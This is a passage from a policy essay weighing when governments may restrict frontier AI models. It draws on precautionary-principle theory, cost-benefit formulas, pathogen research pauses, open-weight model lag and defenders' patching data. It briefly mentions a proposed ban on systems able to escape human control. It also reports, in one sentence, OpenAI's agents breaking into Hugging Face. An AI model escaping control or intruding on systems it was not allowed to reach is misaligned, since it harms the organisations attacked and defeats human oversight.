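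Denying people a new benefit is still morally different from taking away something they rely on. A hospital that has never used a model is no worse protected after a ban than before, unless attackers have improved in the meantime. But a sudden shutdown exposes a hospital that has built its defences around the model. The state therefore has more reason to act before deployment, and to arrange a transition if it acts later. The objection has little force against investigation and preparation, because they withhold the model from almost no one.

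### Whom the state must protect

The June order restricted only foreign persons, which was an odd way to carry out a duty to protect the public, because an American criminal could do as much damage to an American hospital as a foreign criminal could. The order makes more sense as protection against foreign intelligence services, the danger Lutnick cited. He may also have limited it to foreign persons because export law was the authority available to him, so the wording alone doesn't prove that officials were indifferent to crime at home.

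Nationality is also a poor guide to who deserves protection. An engineer working in Chicago on a temporary visa obeys American law and pays American taxes, so the social-contract argument covers her as well as her American colleagues. The European Convention also protects non-nationals, since it secures rights to everyone within a state's jurisdiction.

Hospitals in Britain have a weaker claim on the US government because they aren't subject to its laws. The duty to prevent cross-border harm would at most require the United States to take care that people in America do not attack them, not to keep supplying them with a useful product. Even this limited duty is a poor justification for the order, under which Americans could still have used Fable 5 against targets abroad. Anthropic's decision to switch the models off for everyone gave foreigners more protection from American misuse than the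 order required.

### The British call for an AI bill

In Britain, Parliament's Joint Committee on Human Rights, which has members from both Houses, has treated the duty to protect as a practical question of legislation. Its report *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI*, published on 14 September 2026, calls for a dedicated AI bill and a new regulator. The committee's main concerns were discrimination, privacy and people's ability to get a remedy, so most of the report deals with harms that are already happening rather than with catastrophic misuse.

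The committee's reasoning nonetheless applies to frontier models. It argued that AI can do harm quickly and on a huge scale, and that those best able to prevent the harm should be responsible for it. British law mostly applies once someone uses a system, which leaves the burden on users rather than designers. According to the committee's press release, *Wide-ranging AI Bill needed to address severe human rights risks* (2026), regulators can't test a system before its release or block one that poses unacceptable risks. Developers work voluntarily with the AI Security Institute, which has no statutory power. TRT Haber's *İngiliz Parlamentosu’ndan yapay zeka yasası çağrısı* reported that the committee's chair, Alex Sobel, criticised the government for waiting to see what happens, which he said would make it notice growing risks too late.

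The proposed remedies match all three duties. Mondaq's *Joint Committee On Human Rights Publishes Report On The Regulation Of AI* explains that developers of powerful models would have to submit new models to the institute for testing. The regulator would have to approve high-risk uses in advance, and if it found unacceptable risks, it could stop a launch or order a system off the market. Not every witness thought new law was essential. The Information Commissioner's Office, which enforces data protection law, told the committee that the privacy problems were complex but not "insurmountable under the current legislation".

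The committee also wanted a ban on developing and providing very powerful systems that risk widespread and very serious harm, including systems able to escape human control. According to Rijo (2026) in *UK government faces 2-month deadline to answer MPs and peers on AI*, a public consultation would settle the exact list of prohibited practices. The ban could be part of a duty to protect if "risk" means a danger that officials have investigated and found credible, but it would go further than uncertainty alone can justify if "risk" means only that nobody can rule the danger out.

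In the King's Speech of July 2024, ministers promised to seek legislation for the most powerful models, according to Rijo. In their response to the committee, they said only that they would keep the existing framework under review, as summarised in the Society for Computers & Law's *This week's Tech-law round-up*. They did not commit to an AI bill, a statutory regulator or a statutory role for the institute. They defend the existing approach largely by pointing to the institute. In September, a government spokesperson answered the report by calling the institute the best-resourced body of its kind in the world, according to MyJoyOnline's *UK lawmakers demand new law to address AI threat to human rights*.

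The Prime Minister, Andy Burnham, spoke more urgently to a committee of MPs. He warned that AI which could improve itself without human direction would be a dangerous tipping point, and announced a cabinet committee on AI that he would chair. But he announced no power to compel companies, and instead asked them to be transparent and offered them the institute's help with testing, according to 10 Downing Street's account of the speech, *We need to draw a line in the sand*.

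A second parliamentary committee, on business and science, also asked for legislation. Society for Computers & Law's *House of Commons Select Committee calls for an AI Safety and Security* reports that the committee wanted a regulator able to delay or prohibit deployment and to pause high-risk training. Ministers would decide which risks society should accept, using technical evidence from the AI Security Institute, so elected politicians would be answerable for a decision to do nothing.

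The government can fairly say that it already investigates frontier models, since the institute has tested several, including Fable 5. European human-rights law also gives countries considerable choice about how to protect people, so refusing to promise a bill is not in itself a breach. But the testing depends on developers' consent, and the institute could not compel a developer to submit a dangerous model. Ministers could hardly claim to be unaware of this, since two parliamentary reports have warned them.

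## Whether to act before the danger is proved

The regulator that the two British committees want would often have to decide on incomplete evidence. It would then rely on premise 5, that the state may act before the danger is proved if the possible harm is severe enough. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* calls this difficulty an "evidence dilemma". Xavier (2026) explains in *Governing frontier general-purpose AI in the public sector* that a government that acts too early may lock in badly aimed rules, while one that waits may leave people exposed to serious harm. He concludes that governments can't wait for definitive proof of every risk, but that speculation alone can't justify broad restrictions.

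Since the 1980s, environmental regulators have argued about whether to act before a danger is proved. Their debate is about the precautionary principle, which people often sum up as "better safe than sorry".

### The weak and strong versions

The best-known weak version of the precautionary principle is Principle 15 of the United Nations' *Rio Declaration on Environment and Development* (1992). Under Principle 15, governments facing a threat of serious or irreversible damage should not use "lack of full scientific certainty" as a reason to postpone cost-effective measures against it.

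Principle 15 of the Rio Declaration removes an excuse for delay and does little more. Applied to AI, it means an official can't dismiss a reported jailbreak merely because nobody has proved it dangerous. But the official may still decide that the threat isn't serious or that a restriction would cost too much. The principle also doesn't specify how much evidence should lead a government to act.

In *Beyond the Precautionary Principle*, the legal scholar Sunstein (2003) calls the weak version of the precautionary principle a truism, since people buy smoke alarms without proof that their house will burn. He still thinks it useful, because some people demand certainty. In a survey he cites, nearly one in five Americans opposed costly steps against global warming until people were sure it was a problem. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Precautionary Principles* notes that by the time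 scientists had established that asbestos caused lung disease, it was often too late to prevent severe damage.

The strong version of the precautionary principle comes from a meeting of 32 scientists, lawyers and activists at Wingspread, a conference centre in Wisconsin. SEHN, the environmental health network that convened the meeting, reports in *Wingspread Conference on the Precautionary Principle* (1998) that the participants agreed people should take precautions even if science has not fully established cause and effect. They also agreed that the proponent of an activity, "rather than the public, should bear the burden of proof". SEHN explained that those responsible for an activity must vouch for its harmlessness.

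Who bears the burden of proof matters most when nobody knows whether a model is dangerous. Under Principle 15 of the Rio Declaration, a government that wants to restrict a model still has to make a case that it is dangerous, though the case can be incomplete. If the developer bears the burden, the model stays off the market until the developer makes a case that it is safe.

Sunstein points out that the effect of a rule depends on what it requires the developer to show. Developers can meet a requirement that a model pass a published set of tests, though it is demanding. Requiring them to prove that nobody can misuse the model amounts to a permanent ban, because no number of failed attacks can establish that a model has no jailbreaks.

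There are also positions between the two versions. Sunstein reports four that another legal scholar, Richard Stewart, distinguished. Applied to frontier models, they would run roughly as follows:

- Nonpreclusion: uncertainty about the danger does not stop officials from regulating a model.
- Margin of safety: developers must keep what a model will do well below the level at which testers have found harm.
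- Best available technology: developers must use the best safeguards known, unless they show that the model poses no appreciable risk.
- Prohibition: officials must ban a model that might do substantial harm, unless the developer shows that it poses no appreciable risk.

Premise 5 relies only on the nonpreclusion version of the precautionary principle, which allows the state to act before the danger is proved and leaves the choice of measure open. Refuting the stronger, prohibitory version therefore doesn't refute the premise. But a government that wants to shut a model down needs further justification, because the nonpreclusion version only allows it to consider doing so.

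### Sunstein's objection

Sunstein objects that the strong version of the precautionary principle gives no guidance. Every policy, including doing nothing, carries some risk, so a rule against uncertain risks forbids them all.

His examples come from health and the environment. A regulator that demands long trials of a new medicine protects patients from an unsafe drug, but also keeps a good one from people who will die without it. A ban on nuclear power may increase the use of coal. When the US government considered a stricter limit on arsenic in drinking water, estimates of the lives it would save ranged from about five to more than a hundred a year, and it would cost over $200 million a year. The head of the environmental agency feared that the cost would force some local water systems to close and drive people to private wells with even more arsenic.

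A model that finds software flaws poses the same problem, because nobody can prove that releasing it will do no harm or that keeping it from hospitals will do no harm. If a developer must prove the first claim, then to be consistent, officials must prove the second.

Sunstein thinks the strong version of the precautionary principle seems to offer guidance only because people look at some risks and overlook others. They mind losses more than missed gains, and they overrate dangers that come easily to mind. In June 2026, US officials had a report of Fable 5 giving out restricted information, but nobody could show them the hospital software flaws that defenders would have found with it over the following weeks.

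Defenders of the principle reply that Sunstein has attacked a version few people hold. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that most formulations require a severe danger, not just any risk, and that in well-known past cases the harms of regulating and of not regulating were far from equal. This reply works well for asbestos, where the main cost of acting early was more expensive insulation, but it is less convincing for a dual-use capability, where both regulating and not regulating can cause severe harm.

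The philosopher Steel, in *Philosophy and the Precautionary Principle*, accepts that Sunstein has found a real problem. Raising the amount of evidence required doesn't solve it, he argues, because the harms of the precaution may meet the higher standard too. His solution is proportionality, the idea that the response should match how plausible and how severe the threat is. He divides it into two requirements:

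- Consistency: the rule that justifies a precaution must not also recommend against it.
- Efficiency: among the precautions that pass this test, officials should prefer the less costly.

Suppose officials shut down a model under the rule "stop anything that might lead to deaths in hospitals". The shutdown might itself do so by leaving security flaws unrepaired, so the rule would also forbid the shutdown, which therefore fails the consistency test. Under a stricter rule, such as "stop anything that testers have shown can disable a hospital", the shutdown passes if testers have shown that the model can do this and nobody has comparable evidence that the shutdown can. Efficiency then requires officials to ask whether a less disruptive measure would also work, such as restricting the model's hacking functions to identified users.

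Steel's test keeps the principle coherent, but it makes quick bans harder to justify. Officials have to apply the same standard of evidence to the harms their order might cause as to the harms it is meant to prevent, so they have to look for both. Steel also warns against making this comparison in a way that turns uncertainty into a reason for endless delay.

For the weak version of the precautionary principle, Sunstein suggests matching the response to the strength of the evidence. Weak evidence of harm might justify only more research, somewhat stronger evidence might justify telling the public, and still stronger evidence might justify controls. A credible report of a jailbreak would fall at the lower end of this scale until testers found out what the jailbreak could do.

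### Preparing for the worst case

Some supporters of precaution would rather not weigh probabilities that nobody knows. They prefer maximin, the rule of choosing the option whose worst outcome is the least bad. John Rawls used it to argue for his principles of justice.

In a 1975 reply to Rawls, the economist John Harsanyi criticized maximin, the rule of choosing the option whose worst outcome is least bad. He imagined a New Yorker with two job offers, a dull and badly paid one at home and an excellent one in Chicago that requires a flight. The plane might crash and kill the passenger, so maximin recommends the dull job however safe the plane is. Harsanyi concluded that anyone who followed the rule consistently could hardly cross a street.

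Maximin also ignores the size of the gains it gives up. In an example from the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, one option yields 7 in good conditions and 6 in bad ones, while another yields 15 in good conditions and 5 in bad ones. Maximin selects the first option, giving up a possible gain of 8 to avoid a possible loss of 1, even if the chance of bad conditions is only 1%.

Stephen Gardiner, a philosopher who works on climate change, accepted that maximin fails as a general rule. In *A Core Precautionary Principle* (2006) he drew on Rawls to limit it to decisions that meet four conditions:

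1. Nobody has reliable probabilities for the outcomes.
2. The people deciding care little about what they could gain beyond the minimum that the cautious option guarantees.
3. The options that maximin rejects have unacceptable possible outcomes.
4. The outcomes under consideration are realistic.

Harsanyi's traveller fails at least two of the conditions, because people know roughly how often planes crash and the traveller cares a great deal about the better job. A general ban on a frontier model would usually fail the second condition too. Fable 5's users wanted far more than to avoid a disaster, and some of them were protecting other people. The cautious option must also guarantee an acceptable minimum, and a ban can't do that if attackers have other models.

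The conditions fit some narrow functions much better than they fit a whole model. Very few people lose anything important when a model refuses to give step-by-step help with making a virus more contagious, and giving that help could at worst cause an epidemic. Gardiner's rule therefore supports blocking such help before anyone has proved that the help works, but not banning the whole model.

Steel objects that officials can learn little about hard cases from such easy ones. A precaution that prevents a catastrophe and has almost no drawbacks is justified under nearly every decision rule. His criticism is fair, but a rule for identifying the easy cases still helps a regulator decide which parts of a model to restrict first.

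Requiring outcomes to be realistic answers a problem Neil Manson raised in *Formulating the Precautionary Principle* (2002). If the bare possibility of a catastrophe is enough to justify a precaution, the bare possibility that the precaution will cause a catastrophe is enough to forbid it. Someone can always imagine how a precaution could lead to catastrophe. For example, a ban on a model might weaken an ally's defences, tempt an enemy to attack, and lead to nuclear war. The philosopher Hopster similarly writes that a doom scenario must reach a minimum level of plausibility before it justifies precautions.

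For a frontier model, a plausible scenario would need a known weakness or ability, a user who might exploit it, and a chain of steps that leads to the harm and that experts do not reject. Amazon's report identified a weakness, but Anthropic and the government disagreed about whether it also showed a realistic route to severe harm.

### A break-even calculation

Officials who have a plausible scenario still need to know whether a delay is worth its cost. A delay pays if

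*p* × *r* × *L* > *B* × *d*

where *p* is the chance that the model's release leads to severe misuse, *r* is the share of the resulting loss that the delay would prevent, *L* is the size of the loss, *B* is the benefit that the model brings each month, and *d* is the number of months of delay.

In a hypothetical example, the loss from misuse would be $500 billion, the model brings $1 billion of benefits a month, and officials are considering a one-month delay. If the delay would prevent half of the loss (*r* = 0.5), its expected benefit exceeds its cost when the probability of the loss (*p*) is above 0.4%. If it would prevent only 5% of the loss (*r* = 0.05), *p* has to be above 4%.

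| Chance of severe misuse | Expected loss prevented if *r* = 0.5 | Expected loss prevented if *r* = 0.05 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.05% | $125 million | $12.5 million |
| 0.4% | $1 billion | $100 million |
| 2% | $5 billion | $500 million |
| 4% | $10 billion | $1 billion |

The delay costs $1 billion in every row, so a disagreement about *r* can matter as much as one about *p*. Public debate is mostly about *p*, how dangerous the model is. Premise 6 covers the evidence on *r*, how much harm stopping a deployment prevents.

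When a capability's reach is uncertain, officials may know *p* only as a range, say between 0.05% and 2%. If *r* is 0.05, the delay isn't worthwhile anywhere in that range, because even 2% is below the break-even point. If *r* is 0.5, the break-even point is 0.4%, which lies inside the range, so the formula no longer shows whether the delay is worthwhile.

Taking the middle of the range doesn't settle whether to delay, because the answer depends on which average an official chooses. The ordinary average of 0.05% and 2% is about 1%, which favours the delay. But when estimates differ by a factor of 40, it is just as natural to take the geometric mean, which is as many times larger than the low estimate as it is smaller than the high one. That comes to about 0.3%, which counts against the delay.

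*Philosophical foundations for worst-case arguments* distinguishes two reasons for leaning towards pessimism. One is ambiguity-aversion, the view that people who can't assign precise probabilities should decide as if the probabilities were unfavourable. The other is risk-avoidance, which gives extra weight to bad outcomes even when the probabilities are known. Ordinary people are often risk-avoiding. Sunstein observes that most would accept a certain loss of $20 to escape a 1% chance of losing $1,980, although the average loss from the gamble is only $19.80.

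A third approach is to minimise regret, meaning the difference between a decision's outcome and the best possible outcome. If officials delay and *p* is 0.05%, they have wasted $875 million. If they don't delay and *p* is 2%, they have given up a net saving of $4 billion. The larger regret comes from not delaying, so this rule favours the delay.

All three approaches are vulnerable to Sunstein's objection if officials apply them only to the model. A delay may also lead to a disaster, because defenders go without the tool. If *q* is the chance of that and *M* the loss it would cause, the delay pays only if

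*p* × *r* × *L* > *B* × *d* + *q* × *M*

If *r* is 0.5, a 0.1% chance (*q*) that the delay leads to a $500 billion loss raises the break-even *p* from 0.4% to 0.6%. Officials may know *q* no better than they know *p*. If they assume the worst about the release, they have to assume the worst about the delay too, or explain why the delay's dangers are less plausible.

In *Capability-Based Planning for AI Crisis Preparedness*, Mengesha, Collins and colleagues (2026) recommend that governments look for measures that do well whatever the probabilities turn out to be, instead of ranking threats by likelihood. They point out that an influenza pandemic topped the UK's risk register from 2008 to 2020, but the preparations didn't anticipate a disease like COVID-19, which people without symptoms could spread. In a pilot study, they rated government capabilities against a range of AI crises and compared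 several rules for choosing among them. Mobilising institutions and acting jointly with other countries ranked near the top under most rules.

The exception was a rule that counted only measures decisive enough to stop a crisis. Under that rule, the ability to contain a deployed model ranked highest, though it was decisive in only about a third of the scenarios. The researchers had rated 13 of 65 capabilities, each at most twice, and they treat the rankings as tentative. Still, the pattern suggests that a government can prepare its institutions without agreeing on *p*, but needs a view about the particular crisis before it stops a deployment.

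### When a pause is worth more

The break-even formula treats a delay as a loss of benefits in exchange for some protection. A pause can also bring information, and the economists Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher explained how to value it in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility* (1974). In their example, owners who preserve a natural area this year can still develop it next year, when they will know more about what it is worth, but they can't restore it once they have developed it. Preservation therefore has an extra value, which later writers call option value, even for people indifferent to risk.

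Publishing an open-weight model is irreversible in the same way. In another invented example, a developer is about to publish a model that would bring $20 billion of benefits over its life. Officials think there is a 3% chance that it's dangerous, in which case publication would cause $500 billion of damage. The expected damage is $15 billion, so publishing now has an expected net value of $5 billion, which looks like a good reason to let the developer go ahead.

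Suppose instead that officials delay publication for a month, at a cost of $1 billion in lost benefits, to run a test that will show whether the model is dangerous. They then permit publication only if the model is harmless. The delay gives a 97% chance of $19 billion, so its expected value is $18.4 billion, far more than that of publishing at once. If the test is inconclusive, the developer publishes a month late with the danger unchanged, and the expected value is $4 billion, which is $1 billion less than without the delay.

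When the possible damage is large and permanent, even a test that misses nine dangerous models out of ten can justify a month's wait. If the test detects a dangerous model with probability *s* and never raises a false alarm, waiting is worth about 4 + 14.4*s* billion dollars, which exceeds $5 billion once *s* is above roughly 7%.

If a model runs on the developer's own servers, the developer can release it while testing continues and withdraw it if the testers find a problem. Delaying the release still costs $1 billion. With the other figures unchanged, the delay is worth that cost only if the first month of use would cause more than about 7% of the total damage. This is possible, because a thief can copy a great deal of data in a month, but officials would need some reason to expect it.

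Sunstein (2006), in *Irreversible and Catastrophic*, recommends that regulators act early to preserve the option of preventing irreversible harm when they don't know how large or likely it is. He supports this even though he rejects the strong version of the precautionary principle. He limits the argument in *Two Conceptions of Irreversible Environmental Harm*, where he notes that every loss is in one sense irreversible, because nobody gets the time back. If an oil project starts five years late, people go without its oil for those years. A defender who is attacked during a pause in AI deployment suffers a loss that is permanent in a more serious sense.

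The option value argument only modestly supports the June shutdown. The order was reversible, and new test results arrived before the government lifted it. But testers could have done this work while the public was still using the model. The value of the protection the shutdown added depends on what attackers could have done with the bypass in those 18 days.

Option value is also not a reason to pause deployment unless the pause is meant to answer a question. Officials should be able to name the test they are waiting for, the result that would end the pause, and the date by which they expect it.

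### The dispute over the H5N1 papers

Biologists faced a similar decision in 2011. H5N1 bird flu had killed more than half of the people known to have caught it, but it rarely spread between people. Ron Fouchier's group in Rotterdam and Yoshihiro Kawaoka's in Wisconsin, both with US government funding, made altered viruses that spread through the air between ferrets, which catch flu much as people do. Fouchier submitted his results to *Science* and Kawaoka his to *Nature*.

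Nobody knew whether the altered viruses would also spread between people, how deadly they would be if they did, or whether a hostile group could repeat the work from the published methods. Supporters of publication expected that health officials who knew the mutations could watch for them in wild birds, though nobody could say how many lives that would save.

In December 2011 the US government's advisory board on biosecurity recommended that the journals publish the general findings but leave out the details that would let others repeat the experiments. The board could only advise, but the journals held the papers back. In January 2012 leading flu researchers agreed to suspend such experiments for 60 days, and the pause lasted about a year. Officials also looked for a way to give the missing details only to scientists with a good reason to see them, the option most like a staged release,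 but did not find a workable one.

During the delay, Fouchier explained that the ferrets infected through the air had not died, contrary to what many people had understood from early reports. The board reviewed revised papers in March and changed its advice, supporting Kawaoka's paper unanimously and Fouchier's by 12 votes to 6. The Dutch government had meanwhile required Fouchier to get an export licence before sending his paper to the journal, which it granted in April. *Nature* published Kawaoka's paper in May, and *Science* published Fouchier's in June.

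This was a short pause before an irreversible step, and people learned something from it, so it fits Arrow and Fisher's argument well. But the new information did not settle the question. A third of the board's voting members still opposed full publication of Fouchier's paper after seeing the revised version. The others changed their minds partly because Fouchier gave a clearer account of experiments he had already done, which he could have provided in days.

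Nobody is known to have used the papers to cause harm since, but that doesn't show that the board was wrong to hesitate in December. If the chance of misuse was 1%, a decade would pass without any in 99 cases out of 100.

### The gain-of-function funding pause

The dispute moved from publication to the experiments themselves. Gain-of-function research gives an organism new or stronger abilities, and the worrying kind makes a dangerous virus more contagious or deadlier. In the summer of 2014, a series of accidents in US government laboratories, including one that may have exposed dozens of staff to anthrax, made people less confident that even the best laboratories could contain such a virus.

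Estimates of the danger differed widely. Marc Lipsitch and Thomas Inglesby, two public health researchers, estimated in 2014 that each year of such work in one laboratory carried a 0.01% to 0.1% chance of starting a pandemic. Fouchier replied that, with his laboratory's precautions, this would happen less than once in 33 billion years. The formula for a delay can't help officials much when estimates are this far apart, because almost any break-even point will fall between them.

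On 17 October 2014 the White House stopped new federal funding for experiments expected to make influenza, SARS or MERS viruses more dangerous in mammals, and asked researchers with existing grants to pause voluntarily. The pause initially affected 21 projects. The National Institutes of Health later exempted ten of them, including work on MERS that could help find treatments.

The government used the time to commission a study of about a thousand pages on the risks and benefits. The study could compare the experiments with ordinary work on the same viruses, but there was too little data on laboratory accidents to estimate confidently how likely a pandemic was. The advisory board made its final recommendations in May 2016. The NIH lifted the pause on 19 December 2017, when the health department adopted a system for reviewing the riskiest proposals one by one. Reviewers had to find that a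 project's benefits justified its risks and that no safer method would answer the same question as well. The second condition closely resembles Steel's efficiency requirement.

The pause lasted 38 months, although the board had finished its work after 19. The second half produced rules but no evidence about the danger. Rules can be worth waiting for, but these could have been written faster, and the scientists whose projects stopped bore the burden of the delay. The exemptions were a better feature of the pause because they let officials correct a restriction that was too broad without abandoning it.

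The American government did not give orders to a private company in either case. The advisory board relied on the journals' cooperation, and the funding pause withheld public money, so privately funded laboratories could continue. A government may withhold public money on much weaker grounds than it needs to stop a business from selling its product. The two cases are therefore better evidence about when to take precautions than about whether the state has the right to impose them.

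US policy has become stricter since then. In May 2024 the Biden administration issued a broader policy for research on dangerous pathogens, due to take effect a year later. On 5 May 2025, the day before it took effect, President Trump signed an order that ended federal funding for dangerous gain-of-function research in countries such as China and Iran. The order also required agencies to suspend other federally funded research of this kind at least until a new policy was ready. Institutions that break the rules can lose federal research money for up to five years. The White House science office had 120 days to replace the 2024 policy and missed the deadline. Under the order, the length of the suspension depended on how quickly officials wrote the new policy, not on what researchers learned about the danger.

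## Whether stopping a deployment reduces the danger

A government can be right to act early and still achieve little. Under the first half of premise 6, a restriction has to reduce the danger without unacceptable drawbacks. In the break-even formula, that reduction is *r*, the share of the expected loss that a delay would prevent. If attackers switch to another model, *r* falls towards zero. A restriction can also increase the danger, most obviously by taking tools away from defenders.

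### What attackers could use instead

Open-weight models are the most likely substitutes for a model whose deployment is stopped, because their developers can't monitor users or cut them off. Chinese companies now lead in publishing them, and a US order against an American developer doesn't bind those companies. How long an order can delay misuse therefore depends largely on how far open-weight models trail the best closed ones, whose parameters stay private.

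Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, combines many benchmarks into one index. In May 2026 it found that the best open-weight models had trailed the best closed models by an average of four months since January.

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) measured hacking ability separately in July. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* reports that two Chinese models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, were 4 to 7 months behind the best closed models. On 70 short tasks, GLM-5.2 did about as well as the best closed models released four months before it. On a simulated 32-step network attack, it got only as far as a closed model almost seven months older. AISI had measured a lag of 6 to 10 months for open-weight models released in the first nine months of 2025.

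The newest estimate does not show the lag narrowing further. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* reports that in October the best open-weight model for hacking, GLM-5.3, matched the scores closed models had reached 6 to 7 months earlier. Epoch and AISI used different tests, so the lag may not have grown.

These figures measure how long ago a closed model reached the level that open models have now, but an official considering a ban needs to know when open models will match the banned one. *How far behind is open-source AI?* (yaroslavvb, 2026) reported in mid-June that GLM-5.2 scored 51 on a general index, matching a closed model from 3.4 months earlier, while Claude Fable 5 already scored 60. This doesn't imply that an open-weight model would match Fable 5 after another 3.4 months, in late September. AISI likewise warns that its results don't predict whether open-weight models will repeat the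 large jump in hacking ability that came with Claude Mythos Preview.

Later tests suggest that whether stopping a deployment reduces the danger depends on the task. In their July assessment of Kimi K3, AISI and CAISI also tested it on 41 real flaws in the Chrome browser's code. Woodward and Rogoyski report that Kimi K3 never ran code of its choice, the most serious outcome, while the strongest closed models did so for an average of 20 of the 41 flaws. An attacker who needed a finished browser exploit could not simply have switched to Kimi K3. A month later, Zhipu AI (Z.ai) announced GLM-5.3, which wrote complete Chrome exploits almost as often as Mythos Preview in Anthropic's own test. If that result is right, the closed models' lead on this task lasted less than five months. On Epoch's broader measure, GLM-5.3 was still at the level of closed models from early 2026, before Mythos Preview.

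An attacker can also make up for a weaker model by trying more often. One full attempt at AISI's simulated attack cost about $85 with Anthropic's older closed models and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, so an attacker could make about 70 attempts with DeepSeek V4-Pro for the price of one with the Anthropic models. More attempts help only if the weaker model can sometimes succeed, and DeepSeek V4-Pro didn't get as far through the network.

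The lag before an equally capable open-weight model appears limits how much misuse even a permanent ban can prevent. Suppose criminals would misuse a model at a steady rate for two years, and the open-weight model appears after six months. If nothing else changes, banning the first model would prevent at most a quarter of the damage, and an 18-day shutdown like the one in June would prevent about 2.5%. The figure may have been close to zero for the outputs in Amazon's report, since Anthropic found that weaker public models could reproduce them.

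An *Economist* editorial carried by Mint argues that Chinese companies may take longer to match Mythos because they have fewer chips and American developers are making it harder to train on their models' answers. It expects a delay of only "months, or a year at most". It also argues that a US ban on Chinese open-weight models would have little effect on that delay, because a vast home market would keep their makers in business.

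Woodward and Rogoyski compare the problem with US controls on strong encryption in the 1990s, which failed because the knowledge spread through academic papers and open-source software. By 2000 the government had largely dismantled those controls. The comparison is only partly apt, because few organisations can afford to train a frontier model, whereas anyone with a computer could run an encryption program. In *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*, Khawam (2026) argues that export controls can still work, but only at the right chokepoints. Advanced chips are an obvious candidate. Controls can do little once a developer has published a model's weights.

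### What a few months can buy

A short lead can be more useful than this arithmetic suggests. If defenders repair a flaw during the six months, attackers can't exploit it afterwards with any model. AISI describes the lag as time for defenders with access to the best closed models to prepare. Project Glasswing is the main test of whether they can use that time.

The public record is clearest for open-source software, where Anthropic reports flaws to each project's maintainers. Openwall (2026), an open-source security site, copied the first figures from Anthropic's dashboard, and Anthropic (2026) has since updated them.

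| Date | Flaws reported to maintainers | Known to be patched | Share patched |
|---|---|---|---|
| 22 May 2026 | 1,596 in 281 projects | 97 | 6% |
| 2 November 2026 | 5,087 in 680 projects | 629 | 12% |

The backlog tripled even though the share doubled. Maintainers fixed about 100 flaws a month while Anthropic reported about 650. At that rate, maintainers would need almost four years to clear the remaining 4,458, even if Anthropic reported no more.

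VulnCheck, a company that sells data on vulnerabilities, gives a bleaker count in *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026). It reports that Anthropic's public ledger marked only 217 of 37,966 findings as fixed, 15 more than in September. This isn't a fair measure of maintainers' speed, because most of the findings had not been made public and many had probably never reached maintainers. The ledger also lags behind the dashboard. In September, Garrity noted in *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In* (2026) that the dashboard showed 421 fixes and the ledger 202. The security writer Schneier complained in *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing Update* (2026) that Anthropic was asking people to trust figures it wouldn't explain in detail.

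Some of the unrepaired flaws matter less than Anthropic first suggested. Among flaws for which the ledger showed ratings from both Anthropic's model and the maintainers, the model rated 91.5% high or critical and the maintainers only 51.3%, according to Garrity. But maintainers had to spend time finding this out. The maintainers of curl, a widely used tool for transferring data, rejected 19 of 34 published reports.

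Organisations that own their code and employ people to repair it have done far better. Anthropic reported in May that Mozilla had fixed 271 vulnerabilities in one version of its Firefox browser while testing Mythos Preview, more than ten times as many as it had found two Firefox versions earlier with an older model. Business customers had also used Claude Opus 4.7 to patch over 2,100 flaws in three weeks. That model was already on general sale, so these repairs are evidence that companies can move quickly, but not that a model had to be restricted for them to do so.

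Official vulnerability records also suggest a surge in repairs, since large vendors usually announce a flaw once they have a fix. In June, major software organisations published about 1,500 serious vulnerabilities, more than 3.5 times the monthly record before Mythos, according to Epoch AI's *Disclosure of serious cyber vulnerabilities spiked around the release of Claude Mythos* (2026). But Epoch AI cautions that some of the rise may come from more people looking for bugs, and it later revised the old record upwards.

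A fix doesn't protect users until they install it, and publishing it can show attackers where the flaw was. In October, Epoch AI reported that GLM-5.3 had used public Firefox fixes that had not yet reached users to build working exploits for six releases, at roughly $1,000 each. A hospital that takes months to update its computers may therefore gain little from a head start of the same length.

The preparation time may be better spent on measures that don't depend on finding every flaw. TechRadar's *Claude flags nearly 500 worrying open source security issues* reports Anthropic's argument that defenders should cut off unnecessary access to code, because this reduces the risk from all its unknown flaws at once. After Anthropic reported one such problem, the developers of OpenSSH, a program for secure remote access, released a version that keeps strangers from reaching about 20% of the code.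 On this evidence, six months is enough for a well-staffed software company to make a large difference, but not for volunteers and hospitals unless somebody pays for more help.

### What defenders lose

Defenders gain preparation time only if they can use the model while attackers can't, and a complete shutdown takes the model away from both. The June order cut off Mythos 5 even for the Glasswing partners, including those Anthropic had added ten days earlier.

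Woodward and Rogoyski write that businesses and government users in allied countries lost the models without warning and usually without any contractual remedy. Some had built them into their daily work and had to stop in the middle of a task. Security teams risked losing more than a few hours of work. Woodward and Rogoyski report that providers of outsourced security monitoring say AI has cut their incident investigations from hours to minutes. They also cite an IBM study in which organisations that made extensive use of security AI and automation saved over $2 million on an average breach. Those organisations may also be better run, so AI probably doesn't account for all of the savings.

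Glasswing's partners found 129,000 flaws between April and July, or about 1,000 a day, so a complete halt of 18 days would have delayed the discovery of about 19,000. That is a rough upper limit, and the true number was probably much smaller because Anthropic's other models stayed available. Where people were already finding flaws faster than they could repair them, a short break in the search may also have done little harm. Woodward and Rogoyski call the danger of losing access prospective rather than immediate, because attackers still get in mostly through basic failings that can be fixed without a frontier model.

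The interruption would matter much more to a defender under attack. When OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July, the company used the open-weight model GLM-5.2 to help defend itself, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*. Hugging Face's chief executive, Clem Delangue, argued that a system that stops one attack can stop millions more. A critic quoted in the same article thought this overstated the benefit, because a ransomware gang can change its tactics in a week and a hospital can't. Attackers and defenders can both use substitutes, which reduces both the benefit and the harm of a ban.

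Staged release avoids much of this loss because vetted defenders keep the model. Their repairs also protect outsiders who run the same software and install the updates. But the developer has to decide who counts as a defender. Anthropic's October scheme covers a wide range of security teams, and CNA's *Anthropic opens its most powerful AI models to more security teams* reports that its least restricted tier is for a small group authorised to test systems such as power grids and bank transfers. A large bank can pass such checks and use the model, but a small clinic with old computers and no security staff probably can't, even though it faces the same attackers.

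In June, officials could have started with a list of approved users and left the Glasswing partners connected while they investigated, but they didn't create the list until two weeks later. If the worry was misuse by strangers, having the list from the first day would have kept most of the protection of a full stop while disrupting much less legitimate use.

### Holding back several generations

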